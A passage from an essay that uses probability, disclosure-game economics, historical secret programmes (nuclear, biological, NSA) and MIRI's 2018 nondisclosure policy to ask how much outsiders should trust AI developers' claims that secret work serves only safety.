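Now suppose the developer does something that 80 per cent of honest developers would do but only 20 per cent of diverting ones, because the diverting ones would lose more by it. The ratio is 4, and the same calculation gives 0.56 / 0.62, or about 90 per cent. Honest developers do this less often than they give the assurance, but it is much better evidence because diverting developers rarely do it.

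### How much belief is enough?

Whether 71 or 90 per cent is enough depends on what the listener stands to lose. Let *B* be the gain from relying on the claim when it is true, *L* the loss from relying on it when it is false, and *p* the listener's belief that it is true. If not relying on the claim counts as zero, relying on it is worthwhile on average only if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*. Rearranging gives a threshold:

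*p* > *L* / (*L* + *B*)

Suppose a legislature is deciding whether to exempt the closed team's 10,000 chips from a reporting rule. If the exemption would bring 1 unit of benefit, through lower costs and protected secrecy, when the claim is true, and do 9 units of harm when it is false, the legislature needs to be more than 90 per cent confident that the claim is true. The assurance raises its confidence from 70 to 71 per cent, while the stronger signal would raise it from 70 to 90.3 per cent, just above the threshold. If the possible harm is 99 units, the threshold rises to 99 per cent and the stronger signal falls well short. To get there from 70 per cent, the legislature would need evidence that an honest developer is more than 42 times as likely to produce as a diverting one. Evidence that 80 per cent of honest developers could produce would meet that standard only if fewer than 2 per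 cent of diverting developers could produce it too.

The assurance by itself would change the legislature's decision only if the threshold for granting the exemption lay between 70 and 71.1 per cent. With a lower threshold, the legislature would have granted the exemption anyway, and with a higher one, the assurance would not be enough.

### Developers that do care about safety

One objection is that this treats developers as salesmen, when many of the people who run and work for them care about safety, as Christiano did at OpenAI. An outsider who knows a developer's people and record might reasonably start at 90 per cent rather than 70.

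That changes the prior, the belief the outsider holds before hearing the assurance, but not the weight of the assurance itself, which would raise this outsider's confidence only from 90 to 90.5 per cent. The outsider may be right to trust the developer, but nearly all of that trust comes from what they already knew.

Caring about safety doesn't make a developer much less likely to give a false assurance. Its executives may not know that the security team has borrowed the model, or may count that as safety work. They may also think that admitting to a small diversion would give a less careful rival an advantage. The 90 per cent of diverting developers that give the assurance could therefore include many that care about safety.

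The assurance would carry more weight if developers were reluctant to say false things, and there is evidence that people are. Farrell and Rabin note that people don't seem to lie as much as game theory suggests they should. In laboratory tests of Crawford and Sobel's theory, *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2009) reports that speakers conveyed less as their interests diverged from the listeners', as predicted, but consistently conveyed more of the truth than the theory allows. If such scruples meant that only 60 per cent of diverting developers would give the assurance, it would raise belief from 70 to 79 per cent, still short of the legislature's 90. Scruples also restrain a developer less when the claim is as vague as "only for safety", which can refer to purpose, use or effect.

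A developer that expects to make many statements might also want to protect its reputation. This encourages honesty most when listeners eventually learn which statements were true, which may never happen with a secret programme. Even repeated conversation has limits when interests conflict. Kuzmics (2025) analysed an adviser and a decision-maker who talk repeatedly about new problems, and found that efficient arrangements that survive renegotiation involve a compromise. The adviser may tell the truth while the decision-maker chooses not to use it fully, or the adviser may exaggerate while the decision-maker pretends to believe it.

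Good intentions make a statement more credible when a speaker with a motive to mislead would not want to make it. Jiang summarises work by Morgan and Stocken (2003) on stock analysts, in which investors can't tell which analysts share their interests. Analysts can credibly convey bad news about a share but not good news, because an analyst with a motive to mislead would want to talk the share up. By the same reasoning, a developer would be easier to believe if it announced that 300 of the closed team's chips had gone to product work last quarter than if it announced that none had.

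## What does the secrecy itself tell outsiders?

An outsider who hears a developer's assurance also knows that the developer is showing nothing to support it. This secrecy can be much stronger evidence than the assurance, which raised the outsider's belief only from 70 to 71 per cent. The strength of the evidence from secrecy depends on how often an honest developer would also have to show nothing.

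### How silence comes to mean the worst

Suppose five developers run closed programmes, in which safety makes up 100, 90, 80, 70 and 60 per cent of the work. Outsiders know these five figures but not which developer each belongs to. Every developer could prove its figure without losing anything, and wants outsiders to think the figure is high.

If all five say nothing, outsiders assume the average, 80 per cent. The developers at 100 and 90 gain by publishing, so they do. Outsiders then know that a silent developer must be at 80, 70 or 60, and assume 70. The developer at 80 now gains by publishing, which brings the average of the last two down to 65, so the developer at 70 publishes as well. Only the developer at 60 is still silent, so outsiders can infer its figure. Economists call this unravelling.

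Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a general result that a salesman who can hide facts about his product but can't misstate them gains nothing by hiding them from a rational buyer. He may be unable to misstate them because the buyer can test the product or because the law forbids false advertising. Any salesman can reveal everything and have his product judged accurately, so none will accept a worse judgement than that. Since a rational buyer's judgements are right on average, a buyer who never underrates a product can't overrate one either. Milgrom credited Sanford Grossman, whose paper on warranties and disclosure also came out in 1981, with essentially the same argument.

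The buyer in this model treats anything the salesman withholds as unfavourable, an attitude Milgrom called "extreme skepticism". The buyer is equally sceptical of vague statements, so if the salesman says a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer may infer that it doesn't exceed it by much. By the same reasoning, if a developer says fewer than 100 people outside the closed team can use its unreleased model, outsiders should assume the number is close to 100.

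Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. A legislator with time to read only five facts about a secret programme is in much the same position if the developer picks them. The legislator would learn more by choosing the questions, and still more by putting the same questions to every developer, because a missing answer would then be easy to see.

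Unravelling requires the listener to notice when something is missing. Milgrom acknowledged that his model lets the buyer verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." Outsiders can't verify that claim when a developer makes it about a secret programme, and they may not know that a particular log or internal report exists.

### How an excuse stops the process

Unravelling also stops if some developers have an excuse for saying nothing. Ronald Dye showed this in 1985 for company managers who sometimes have no news to disclose. Investors can't distinguish a manager without news from one who is hiding bad news, so they don't assume the worst, and managers with bad news can keep quiet. Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon extended the model in 1988 and found that managers disclose more as investors become surer that the managers have news. Similarly, outsiders can't distinguish a developer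 that is legally barred from speaking from one that is hiding bad news.

Let *m* again be the share of a programme's work that is safety work, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. A share *q* of developers can't disclose, for reasons unrelated to *m*. The others can disclose without any direct loss, and do so if their *m* is higher than *t*, the value outsiders would assume after silence.

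The silent developers are then a mixture. The excused ones make up *q* of all developers and have an average *m* of ½. The ones hiding by choice make up (1 − *q*)*t* and have an average *m* of *t*/2. If outsiders are right on average about the whole silent group, then

[*q* × ½ + (1 − *q*)*t* × *t*/2] / [*q* + (1 − *q*)*t*] = *t*

and the solution is *t* = √*q* / (1 + √*q*).

| Developers that can't disclose | What outsiders assume about a silent developer's *m* | Silent developers that are hiding by choice |
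|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 90% |
| 10% | 24% | 68% |
| 25% | 33% | 50% |
| 50% | 41% | 29% |
| 90% | 49% | 5% |

If no developer had an excuse for silence, outsiders would assume the figure for a silent one was zero. If one developer in a hundred has an excuse, nine others can hide by choice. If nine in ten have an excuse, silence hardly counts against anyone, and outsiders assume almost the same 50 per cent as they would have before asking.

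Unravelling can also stop because disclosure harms the developer that discloses. In Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model, managers can disclose, but doing so would help their competitors. Suppose disclosure does every developer as much harm as losing 10 percentage points of public trust. A developer at 20 per cent that proved its figure would end up with a net 10, which is also what outsiders would assume if everyone below 20 per cent stayed silent. So developers above 20 per cent disclose and the rest don't. If the harm rises to 30 points, the threshold rises to 60 per cent, and at 50 points or more nobody discloses. A developer with a respectable programme can therefore rationally refuse to discuss it.

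### The excuse matters more than the silence

The same reasoning applies to whether the invented programme serves only safety. The outsider starts out 70 per cent confident that it does. Suppose developers that divert such programmes to other uses always stay silent, and honest ones provide proof unless they have a good reason not to.

If 90 per cent of honest developers have such a reason, then among 1,000 developers, 630 of the 700 honest ones stay silent, as do all 300 diverting ones. An outsider would then put the chance that a silent developer is honest at 630 / 930, or about 68 per cent. If only 10 per cent of honest developers have to stay silent, that chance falls to 70 / 370, or about 19 per cent.

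The developer has behaved identically in both cases. The 49-point difference comes from how common a good excuse is among honest developers, so an outsider should look at that first. Someone who thinks the two cases equally likely should use the average of the two rates, 50 per cent, and would end up at 54 per cent. If the assurance has the same weight as before, adding it only raises 68 per cent to 69 and 19 per cent to 20.

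The excuse for secrecy is usually just the developer's word, and a developer that uses the programme for other purposes will give it as readily as an honest one. Some excuses are easier to check, though. If an agency classified the programme, it could briefly confirm this, unless the programme's existence is itself secret. No agency can vouch for a trade secret in that way, because the developer decides what to keep confidential.

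A good reason for secrecy can also stop applying. Almost every honest developer would keep a newly found software weakness secret until somebody fixes it, but few would still need to a year after the fix. An outsider could reasonably treat the secrecy as harmless at first and become much more suspicious if it continues long after the fix.

If a developer never comments on internal work of any kind, outsiders can infer nothing from its refusal to discuss a secret safety programme, provided it adopted that policy before the programme began and keeps to it even when the news is good. A developer that publicly assures people that its programme serves only safety has already made an exception for good news, so outsiders may draw inferences from what it refuses to discuss.

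### What could a developer publish safely?

A developer can have a good reason to withhold one fact about its programme but not another. For example, it may need to hide how the closed team gets past a model's safeguards, but that doesn't justify hiding who runs the team. The developer could probably publish the following facts about the invented programme without harm.

| Fact | Risk in publishing it | Would a diverting developer mind? |
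|---|---|---|
| Budget and headcount | Very little if rounded | Hardly, since the 50 people exist either way |
| Share of the company's chips | Might alert rivals to a coming training run, though a delay of some months would help | Hardly, since the programme has 10,000 chips either way |
| Governance: who runs the programme, and who can overrule them | Very little | Perhaps, if the head of products can |
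| Access: how many people outside the team can use the model, and in which departments | Little, if the developer gives no names | Yes, if lawyers or product engineers are among them |
| Rules on the use of results, and the number of exceptions | Little, if the rules don't describe methods | Yes, because it would have to report exceptions or have no rules to show |
| Who imposed the secrecy | None, unless that is classified too | Yes, if it could lift the secrecy itself |

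The last column is as important as the risk. Suppose 90 per cent of honest developers would publish their headcount, and so would 80 per cent of diverting ones. Withholding it lowers an outsider's belief that the developer is honest from 70 to 54 per cent, and publishing it raises that belief only to 72. Now suppose the same 90 per cent of honest developers would publish the access figures, but only 20 per cent of diverting ones would. Withholding those figures lowers the belief from 70 to 23 per cent, and publishing them raises it to 91.

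For methods, by contrast, the earlier calculation, which assumed that 90 per cent of honest developers stay silent, is probably closer to the truth, and belief falls only to 68 per cent. A developer that publishes its headcount and access figures but not its methods is therefore behaving much as an honest developer would. People should worry more about one that publishes its headcount and a long account of its methods but won't say how many product engineers can use the model, even though it has published many more pages.

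All of this assumes that what the developer publishes is true. Unlike Milgrom's salesman, a developer can misstate facts, and it could leave the product engineers out of its access figures. A specific false number is riskier for the developer than a vague assurance, because anyone in the company who knows the real number can recognise the lie. "Four people outside the team used the model last quarter" is therefore a better statement to ask for than "we strictly control access".

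### How people actually judge silence

Unravelling depends on listeners being suspicious enough, and in experiments many are not. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had pairs of people play a disclosure game. The sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could show it or say nothing, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the guess was high. In theory, every sender with a 2 or more should show it, so receivers should respond to silence by guessing 1.

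Senders showed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. Judging by their guesses and reported beliefs, many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. The senders seem to have understood this, since how much they withheld was closely related to what they expected receivers to do, and those expectations were accurate on average.

So a lenient audience both misjudges silence and rewards it. If outsiders held an unexplained gap in the access figures against a developer, more developers would fill in the gap. The finding about feedback is discouraging here, because laboratory players can find out within minutes what a silent sender was hiding, while the public may never learn what a secret programme did.

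### How people judge unsupported claims

People also trust claims more than they should in theory. In *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, the economists Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang gave a sender one of the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The sender chose any set of those numbers as a message, and the receiver saw one number picked at random from the set, according to *Strategic Information Transmission: A Survey of Experiments and Theoretical Foundations* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017). The receiver then chose an action from 1 to 9.

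Cai and Wang focused on the case where the players' interests differ so much that the message should convey nothing. A rational receiver would ignore it and choose the same action every time, which would be 5 if all the numbers were equally likely. Instead, senders told the truth too often and receivers believed them too readily. Average earnings stayed close to the theoretical prediction, so these errors did not make the players better off overall.

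If receivers had allowed properly for the senders' motives, their average choice would have been the same as if they had heard nothing. Groseclose (2021) re-examined the results and found that in every version of the experiment, the average choice had moved in the direction the senders wanted. On his scale from 0 to 1 for how far a sender can fool a receiver, the experiment scores about 0.32.

Another experiment in the survey is closer to the developer's situation, because the speaker wants the same response whatever the truth. Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz had sellers offer an asset whose quality only the sellers knew. Buyers should have been so wary that no trade took place, whether or not the sellers could talk. When sellers could describe the asset as low, medium or high in quality, buyers often believed exaggerated descriptions and bid more than the asset was worth.

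Practice doesn't always correct this. Blume and three colleagues had six senders and six receivers play 20 rounds with shared interests, then 40 rounds with one of several other sets of incentives. The players could see senders' past messages and what had been true when they were sent, but some receivers kept following recommendations that themselves showed they should not be followed. The survey calls this "sucker behavior".

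The results for senders are more encouraging. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* describes a common pattern over 25 years of such experiments, in which senders naively exaggerate by adding an amount to the truth. A careful listener could subtract that amount and learn more than theory allows. However, it is doubtful that this applies to a company, because laboratory senders are individuals making quick decisions for modest sums, while lawyers and communications staff may spend a week on a developer's statement. Listeners differ much less between the two settings, so their credulity may carry over better than the senders' honesty.

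### Public distrust is not evidence either

Opinion polls seem to suggest the opposite, since they show a good deal of distrust of AI companies. In a Pew Research Center survey conducted in August 2024 and published in April 2025, 59 per cent of 5,410 American adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. So did 55 per cent of the roughly 1,000 AI experts that Pew surveyed separately. When Gallup polled just over 3,000 American adults in spring 2025, about seven in ten wanted independent experts to carry out safety tests on AI systems.

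These results are compatible with the experiments because Pew asked how companies behave in general. A person could answer "not much" and still read a particular company's silence too kindly, or take a well-written announcement at face value. A low opinion of the industry affects only the outsider's starting belief, not how much a given silence should change it.

The polls also don't show whether any developer is telling the truth. Respondents to a general survey have no access to job logs, and they would distrust a developer that was diverting chips just as much as one that was legally barred from defending itself.

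The size of the mistake depends on how many honest developers have to stay silent. Someone who treats silence as uninformative stays at 70 per cent, which is 2 points too high if nine in ten honest developers have to stay silent and 51 points too high if one in ten does. Someone who treats silence as proof of diversion drops to zero, which is 68 points too low in the first case and 19 points too low in the second.

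## How have assurances about secret government programmes turned out?

Governments gave assurances about secret work long before AI developers did. Some of their secrets have since come out, so readers can compare what officials said with what they were doing. The four cases below concern nuclear experiments, American biodefence, Soviet biological weapons and telephone records.

### Nuclear experiments during a test moratorium

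The United States suspended nuclear weapons tests on 31 October 1958, and the Soviet Union followed in November. A year later, Eisenhower (1959), in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, promised not to resume tests without announcing it first. He added that the country would continue its "active program of weapon research, development and laboratory-type experimentation". Two weeks later, scientists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in New Mexico carried out the first of 35 secret experiments, now known as hydronuclear experiments, which combined high explosive with a little nuclear material.

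Inside the government, the justification was safety. A nuclear weapon contains ordinary explosive, and its designers want to be sure that if an accident sets off the explosive, it won't cause a nuclear explosion. In June 1959 two Los Alamos scientists warned that several weapons in the stockpile or about to enter it might not meet this standard.

The public didn't hear this justification, because officials expected it to cause alarm. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records a White House meeting in September 1959 at which the diplomat Douglas Dillon warned against calling the experiments safety tests. Eisenhower wanted to avoid the words "weapons" and "tests", and saw no need for a public statement. His science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, thought it would be intellectually honest to call the work experimental research, as long as the scientists designed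 it to avoid any possibility of an explosion. The British government knew about the plan. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Secretary of State Christian Herter suggested to British leaders that the public explanation for any detectable nuclear explosion could be "an accident".

Outsiders could see almost nothing of the hydronuclear experiments, which took place underground at a remote site. The government didn't invite independent experts to examine them, though it did so in 1993 for Skipjack, a classified encryption method. Hardly anyone outside Los Alamos noticed the experiments until Kistiakowsky published a memoir in 1976. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987), a report published by the laboratory, gave a fuller account.

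Their account largely supports the safety justification. The military had halted production of some weapons and restricted how people handled them before the experiments began, which would be odd if the danger were a pretext. The experiments also led to a safer version of one weapon. When an American bomber crashed near Palomares in Spain in 1966, the explosive in at least one of its bombs went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. Thorn and Westervelt estimate that an unmodified bomb would have been over 1,000 times as likely to cause a sizeable nuclear blast. The scientists also kept within the limit Eisenhower had approved. No experiment was to release more nuclear energy than a pound of high explosive, and the largest release was equivalent to four-tenths of a pound.

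However, the programme also served purposes other than safety. Some experiments collected general data on nuclear materials, which the laboratory needed for predicting safety but could presumably use for other things too. The largest release came from an experiment in June 1961 for which Thorn and Westervelt give no particular safety reason. They also say that the programme restored some of the laboratory's ability to carry out nuclear tests and preserved design skills that proved essential when full testing resumed later that year. But they thought the experiments could contribute essentially nothing to the design of newer types of weapon.

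Los Alamos had an interest in telling the story this way, and the 1987 report concludes that test bans are risky for a country that relies on nuclear weapons. The 1959 memoranda are better evidence of purpose, because officials had little reason to invent a safety problem in a top-secret meeting.

But officials could also use safety to justify full weapons tests. In June 1960 Eisenhower asked why the country shouldn't carry out unannounced weapons tests. John McCone, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, reviewed what was needed and wrote in *Memorandum for the Files by McCone* that prompt tests for the Minuteman and Polaris missiles and a smaller weapon were "justified on the basis of safety and dependability". He thought one or two tests could stay secret but that a useful series would probably reach the press. The United States didn't resume testing until after the Soviet Union did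 in September 1961.

The secrecy also kept useful information from the government's own officials. In the late 1970s the Carter administration argued at length over whether a permanent test ban should allow small experiments of this kind. According to Thorn and Westervelt, most people in that debate didn't know that Los Alamos had already done them.

### Biodefence that resembled weapons work

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but allows countries to keep dangerous microbes for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Whether a laboratory is complying can therefore depend on why it is doing the work. Unlike the treaty on the spread of nuclear weapons, the convention has no inspectors, but its members agreed to exchange annual declarations. The United States had long presented its own declarations as a model for others, according to Tucker's *Biological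 Threat Assessment* (2004).

Three secret projects were missing from them. They became public on 4 September 2001, when Miller, Engelberg and Broad (2001), in *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits*, described them in *The New York Times*:

- Clear Vision, in which the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) built and tested a model of a Soviet biological bomb, without the fuse and other parts it would have needed to work
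- Bacchus, in which the Pentagon built a small production plant from commercially available equipment and ran it with harmless microbes
- Jefferson, a Pentagon plan to recreate a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had described, to see whether the American vaccine worked against it

The White House acknowledged the research the same day and called it purely defensive (RFE/RL, 2001). Pentagon spokeswoman Victoria Clarke said the United States had complied with the convention "in all instances" (International Information Programs, *Transcript*, 2001).

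There are good reasons to believe the claim about purpose. The CIA first tried to find or buy one of the Soviet bombs, and American officials asked Russia for a sample of the anthrax strain. They turned to making their own only after these attempts failed. A review led by a White House lawyer also concluded that Clear Vision was lawful. No evidence has emerged that anyone involved wanted a usable weapon, but this lack of evidence is only weak reassurance. Enemark notes in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* that the three reporters' work seems to be the only public source on the projects.

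Even people who accepted the purpose disagreed about whether the work was legal. Whether a country may hold microbes under the convention depends on its purpose for them, but the convention bans weapons and equipment "designed" for hostile use. Enemark gives the example of a rifle, which is designed to fire bullets even if someone uses it to stir paint. On this reading, a defensive purpose can't excuse building a bomb. He considers Clear Vision the project most likely to have broken the convention, Bacchus questionable, and Jefferson the closest to permissible. He also notes that American criminal law, unlike the convention, makes an exception for delivery systems with a peaceful purpose, which may have led officials to think Clear Vision was legitimate.

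James Leonard, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the convention, told the *Times* that the work its reporters described to him was "foolish, but not illegal". By 2004 he was more worried, and *Biodefense crossing the line*, which he wrote with Leitenberg and Spertzel, warned that a planned biodefence centre in Maryland might cross from defence into offence. The centre's deputy director had summed up some of its tasks in a list of verbs, from "acquire" and "grow" to "package" and "disperse", and Enemark says the list would describe an offensive programme equally well. The convention's reliance on intent still has defenders. NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) calls the convention's definition resilient because it doesn't depend on a list of technologies that would go out of date.

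The assurance about oversight held up less well than the one about purpose. Brugger's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* quotes Clarke as saying that all the work had gone through thorough briefings and legal reviews. But officials told Miller and colleagues that the Pentagon had not reported its plant to the White House, and that the White House had learned of Clear Vision only once it was under way. They also said that nobody had briefed President Clinton on the projects, so he could have sincerely assured the public that American biodefence was purely defensive without knowing what it included. The chief executive of the invented AI developer would be in the same position if the security team had borrowed the closed team's model without telling anyone.

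Accounts also differ on what Congress knew. Tucker writes that for two decades the government described its threat studies to Congress in unclassified annual reports, but that in the late 1990s agencies began secret studies without telling Congress of the change. The CIA's spokesman said the agency had briefed the appropriate committees.

Whatever their purpose, the projects may have made the convention harder to enforce. A European official quoted by Brugger expected other countries to find it easier to pass off their own work as biodefence. Some former Clinton officials admitted that the United States would have protested loudly if a country it distrusted had done the same things. The arms control researcher Milton Leitenberg met this problem in 1970, when he tried to find features that separate offensive from defensive research. In *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological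 Weapons Related Research*, he recalls concluding that the distinction could perhaps be drawn, but that it depended largely on what one already knew or suspected about the country's whole programme, which he acknowledged was circular.

### A weapons programme with a civilian name

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and said that its biological programme was defensive. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, which developed biological weapons but was officially a civilian organisation that made vaccines and other medical products. Biopreparat did make these products, so the government always had some genuine civilian work to point to.

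Outsiders had one large clue, a 1979 anthrax outbreak that killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military microbiology laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American officials suspected an accident at the laboratory. When a Soviet delegation presented the meat explanation to American scientists in 1988, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson was among those who found it plausible.

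The following year Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and told British officials about the weapons work. When British and American specialists visited several Biopreparat sites in January 1991, their hosts still said that the work was defensive. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat manager and one of the hosts, moved to the United States in 1992 and later described how the organisation had deceived its visitors.

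Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the offensive programme had existed and ordered it to stop. He also acknowledged that military work had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Meselson and his colleagues then investigated in the city and reported in 1994 that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory. Meselson later wrote in The New York Review of Books that the Soviet Union had expanded its programme after the convention made it illegal.

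According to Miller and colleagues, the Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people. McCone had expected even a short series of nuclear tests to become public because so many people would be involved. The Soviet state evidently kept a much larger group quiet for much longer, although American intelligence suspected the programme existed. In 1993 Russia's foreign intelligence service published a list of signs that a country might have biological weapons, including secret biomedical facilities, vaccine stocks beyond peacetime needs and unusual outbreaks. Leitenberg observed that these signs would have identified the Soviet programme all along.

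### The value of telephone records

In October 2001 the US National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. The records listed the phone numbers and the time and length of each call, but not what anyone said. From 2006 the NSA collected them under orders from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which normally sits in secret.

*USA Today* reported in 2006 that the National Security Agency (NSA) had a large database of call records, but the government didn't confirm it. At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir," and then, "Not wittingly." Three months later *The Guardian* published a secret court order for call records, which Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked.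 Clapper apologised for his answer, calling it "clearly erroneous".

Officials then defended the programme, saying that the records were valuable and that the NSA used them only against terrorism, under strict rules. General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, said that this programme and another, aimed at foreigners abroad, had helped to prevent more than 50 potential terrorist events.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency whose members could see the classified evidence, reported on both claims in January 2014. Only 12 of the 54 events on the government's list involved the legal authority behind the telephone programme. The Board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, the programme had arguably helped to identify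 one unknown terrorism suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the Federal Bureau of Investigation might have found anyway. More often, the records provided extra leads about known suspects or suggested that a foreign plot had no American connection.

Three of the five members concluded that the programme lacked a proper legal basis and should end. The other two disagreed and thought the majority had measured the programme's value too narrowly. Their point is fair, because the programme was meant partly to rule things out, but it is a much more modest defence than a list of more than 50 events.

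The Board considered whether the NSA had used the records only against terrorism, and found no evidence of bad faith or significant intentional misuse. But the NSA had broken the strict rules on how it could use them. In 2009 the government told the court that the NSA had been automatically comparing new records with an alert list of almost 18,000 numbers, fewer than 2,000 of which had met the standard of suspicion that the court required. This had gone on for more than two and a half years, while the court kept renewing the programme on the basis of inaccurate descriptions. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

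### How the assurances compare

| Programme | What officials claimed | How the claim turned out | Time from start to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydronuclear experiments | Privately, that they were needed for safety; publicly, only "laboratory-type experimentation" | Safety was the main purpose, but the work had other uses | 16 years to the memoir, 27 to the detailed account |
| American biodefence | It was purely defensive and lawful | No evidence of an offensive purpose; legality and effect disputed | 4 years |
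| Biopreparat | It was civilian, and Soviet biological work was defensive | False | About 18 years to the official admission |
| Telephone records | First that no such collection existed, later that it was valuable and under strict control | The denial was false, the claims of value mostly unsupported, and the NSA had broken the rules for years | Nearly 12 years |

Only the Soviet government is known to have lied about a programme's basic purpose. In the American cases, claims about purpose held up better than other claims, such as those about whether the programme existed, who had reviewed it, whether staff followed the rules and how much good it did. An outsider who worries only about whether a developer has secret bad intentions may therefore overlook the claims that are more likely to be false.

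The American and Soviet governments both described their biological work as defensive, so the word did not help anyone tell the two programmes apart. Someone who believed the Americans and not the Soviets would have been right about each programme's purpose, but only because of what they already thought of the two governments.

These programmes became public because Kistiakowsky wrote a memoir, officials talked to reporters, Pasechnik defected and Snowden leaked documents, not because their governments had planned to disclose them. Such disclosures can come too late to affect the decisions that depended on the assurance. If a legislature exempted the invented developer's 10,000 chips from a reporting rule and learned only from a memoir 16 years later whether that was a mistake, the chips would already have been scrapped.

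### Why the cases give no rate

These cases are among the best documented, and only programmes that have come to light can be counted. Whether a programme comes to light may depend on whether the assurance about it was true, so these cases don't establish that one secret programme in four rests on a lie, or that the other three are more or less what officials say they are.

Suppose governments say that each of 1,000 secret programmes serves only its declared purpose, and that this is false for 300 of them, or 30 per cent. If scandal attracts leakers and reporters, perhaps 10 per cent of the 300 come to light but only 1 per cent of the other 700. The public then knows of 30 false assurances and 7 true ones, so 81 per cent of the known assurances are false. If governments instead readily declassify work they are proud of and keep the rest secret, perhaps 10 per cent of the 700 come to light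 but only 1 per cent of the 300. The public then knows of 70 true assurances and 3 false ones, so only 4 per cent of the known assurances are false.

More examples wouldn't solve this problem unless somebody also knew how likely each kind of programme was to become public. Delays in disclosure make the problem worse, because many programmes that began in the past decade would still be secret, and those are most like what AI developers are doing now.

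The cases can still show what is possible. A government ran an illegal weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff while belonging to the treaty that banned it, a possibility someone could still have denied before 1992.

### How a company differs from a state

A company has weaker means of keeping people quiet than a state does. It can dismiss or sue employees who talk, but it generally can't have them imprisoned just for breaking a confidentiality agreement, and its staff often leave to work for competitors. A company's secrets may therefore come out sooner. But the invented programme has only 50 people, and each of them may have a large financial stake in the company.

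A company also has someone above it. A legislature or court with the right powers can order a developer to hand over its computing logs, whereas nobody could compel the Soviet Union to open Biopreparat. (A government that wants the developer's models for its own secret work may be less keen to ask.)

But if a company's secret doesn't come out early, it may never come out. The 1959 memoranda survived in government archives, so historians could eventually publish them. The Obama administration's executive order on classification automatically makes most historically valuable records public after 25 years. Trade secrets have no set disclosure date, and a company can delete its old job logs unless a law, contract or lawsuit requires it to keep them. The company may also no longer exist after 25 years.

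Finally, outsiders could judge the American and Soviet biological programmes against a treaty, and the NSA's against court orders. Enemark could base an argument about Clear Vision on the word "designed" because diplomats had chosen the convention's wording carefully. A developer that says its programme is "only for safety" has usually written that brief standard itself and can decide later what it means.

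## How have AI organisations' assurances about undisclosed safety work turned out?

Historians can't yet consult archives of AI organisations' secret safety work, but in a few cases enough has come out to compare an organisation's assurances with what happened next. In one of the earliest cases, a charity asked donors to fund research they couldn't read.

### A charity stops publishing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, known for highly mathematical work on aligning advanced AI. In November 2018 its executive director, Nate Soares, announced in MIRI's *2018 Update* that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said in Axios' *Breaking with tradition,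 AI research group goes radio silent* that the move would at least generate data about its consequences.

One of Soares's main worries was that insights about alignment might also help people build more capable AI. In his view, MIRI should publish its discoveries widely if they were like interval arithmetic, a way of calculating with upper and lower bounds that keeps errors under control but doesn't make computers any faster. They might instead be like probability theory, which can't recognise a picture of a cat by itself but was central to the discovery of systems that can. Soares thought it was very hard to predict which kind of discovery MIRI would make, and that finding out could take years.

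He also expected secrecy to speed up the research. MIRI's researchers had been avoiding ideas whose consequences they hadn't thought through, and they reported thinking more freely in closed meetings. Explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took time, and he doubted they would get much from them. In his analogy, most scientists could skip Michael Faraday's notebooks on electricity and wait for James Clerk Maxwell's equations.

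Soares acknowledged that keeping research undisclosed would make it harder for MIRI to recruit people and get useful criticism, and harder for donors to tell whether its work was worth supporting.

MIRI made a more modest claim than the invented developer does. It said its purpose was to make progress on alignment, but admitted that its work might also advance capabilities, and used that possibility as an argument for secrecy.

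### The donor's dilemma

A month later Larks, a pseudonymous reviewer who compared AI safety organisations every year for donors, accepted that some safety research might have to be secret and that MIRI was the sort of place where this could happen. But Larks noted that a group might also publish nothing because it has failed to produce anything publishable, because its members enjoy believing that they have exciting secrets, or because they are doing something bad and hope nobody finds out.

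Donors therefore had a dilemma. If they supported anyone who said "trust me, it's very important and has to be secret", charlatans could exploit them. If they refused, researchers would have a financial reason to publish dangerous ideas. Unravelling has the same drawback as refusing, because the pressure on honest organisations to reveal harmless facts can also push them to reveal harmful ones.

Larks discussed three ways out:

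- Donors could rely on researchers with impeccable morals, whose moral code they understood and trusted. Larks didn't think MIRI met this standard, and didn't think many other organisations did either.
- Major donors could read the secret work and vouch for it to smaller ones. If MIRI was doing this, it hadn't told Larks.
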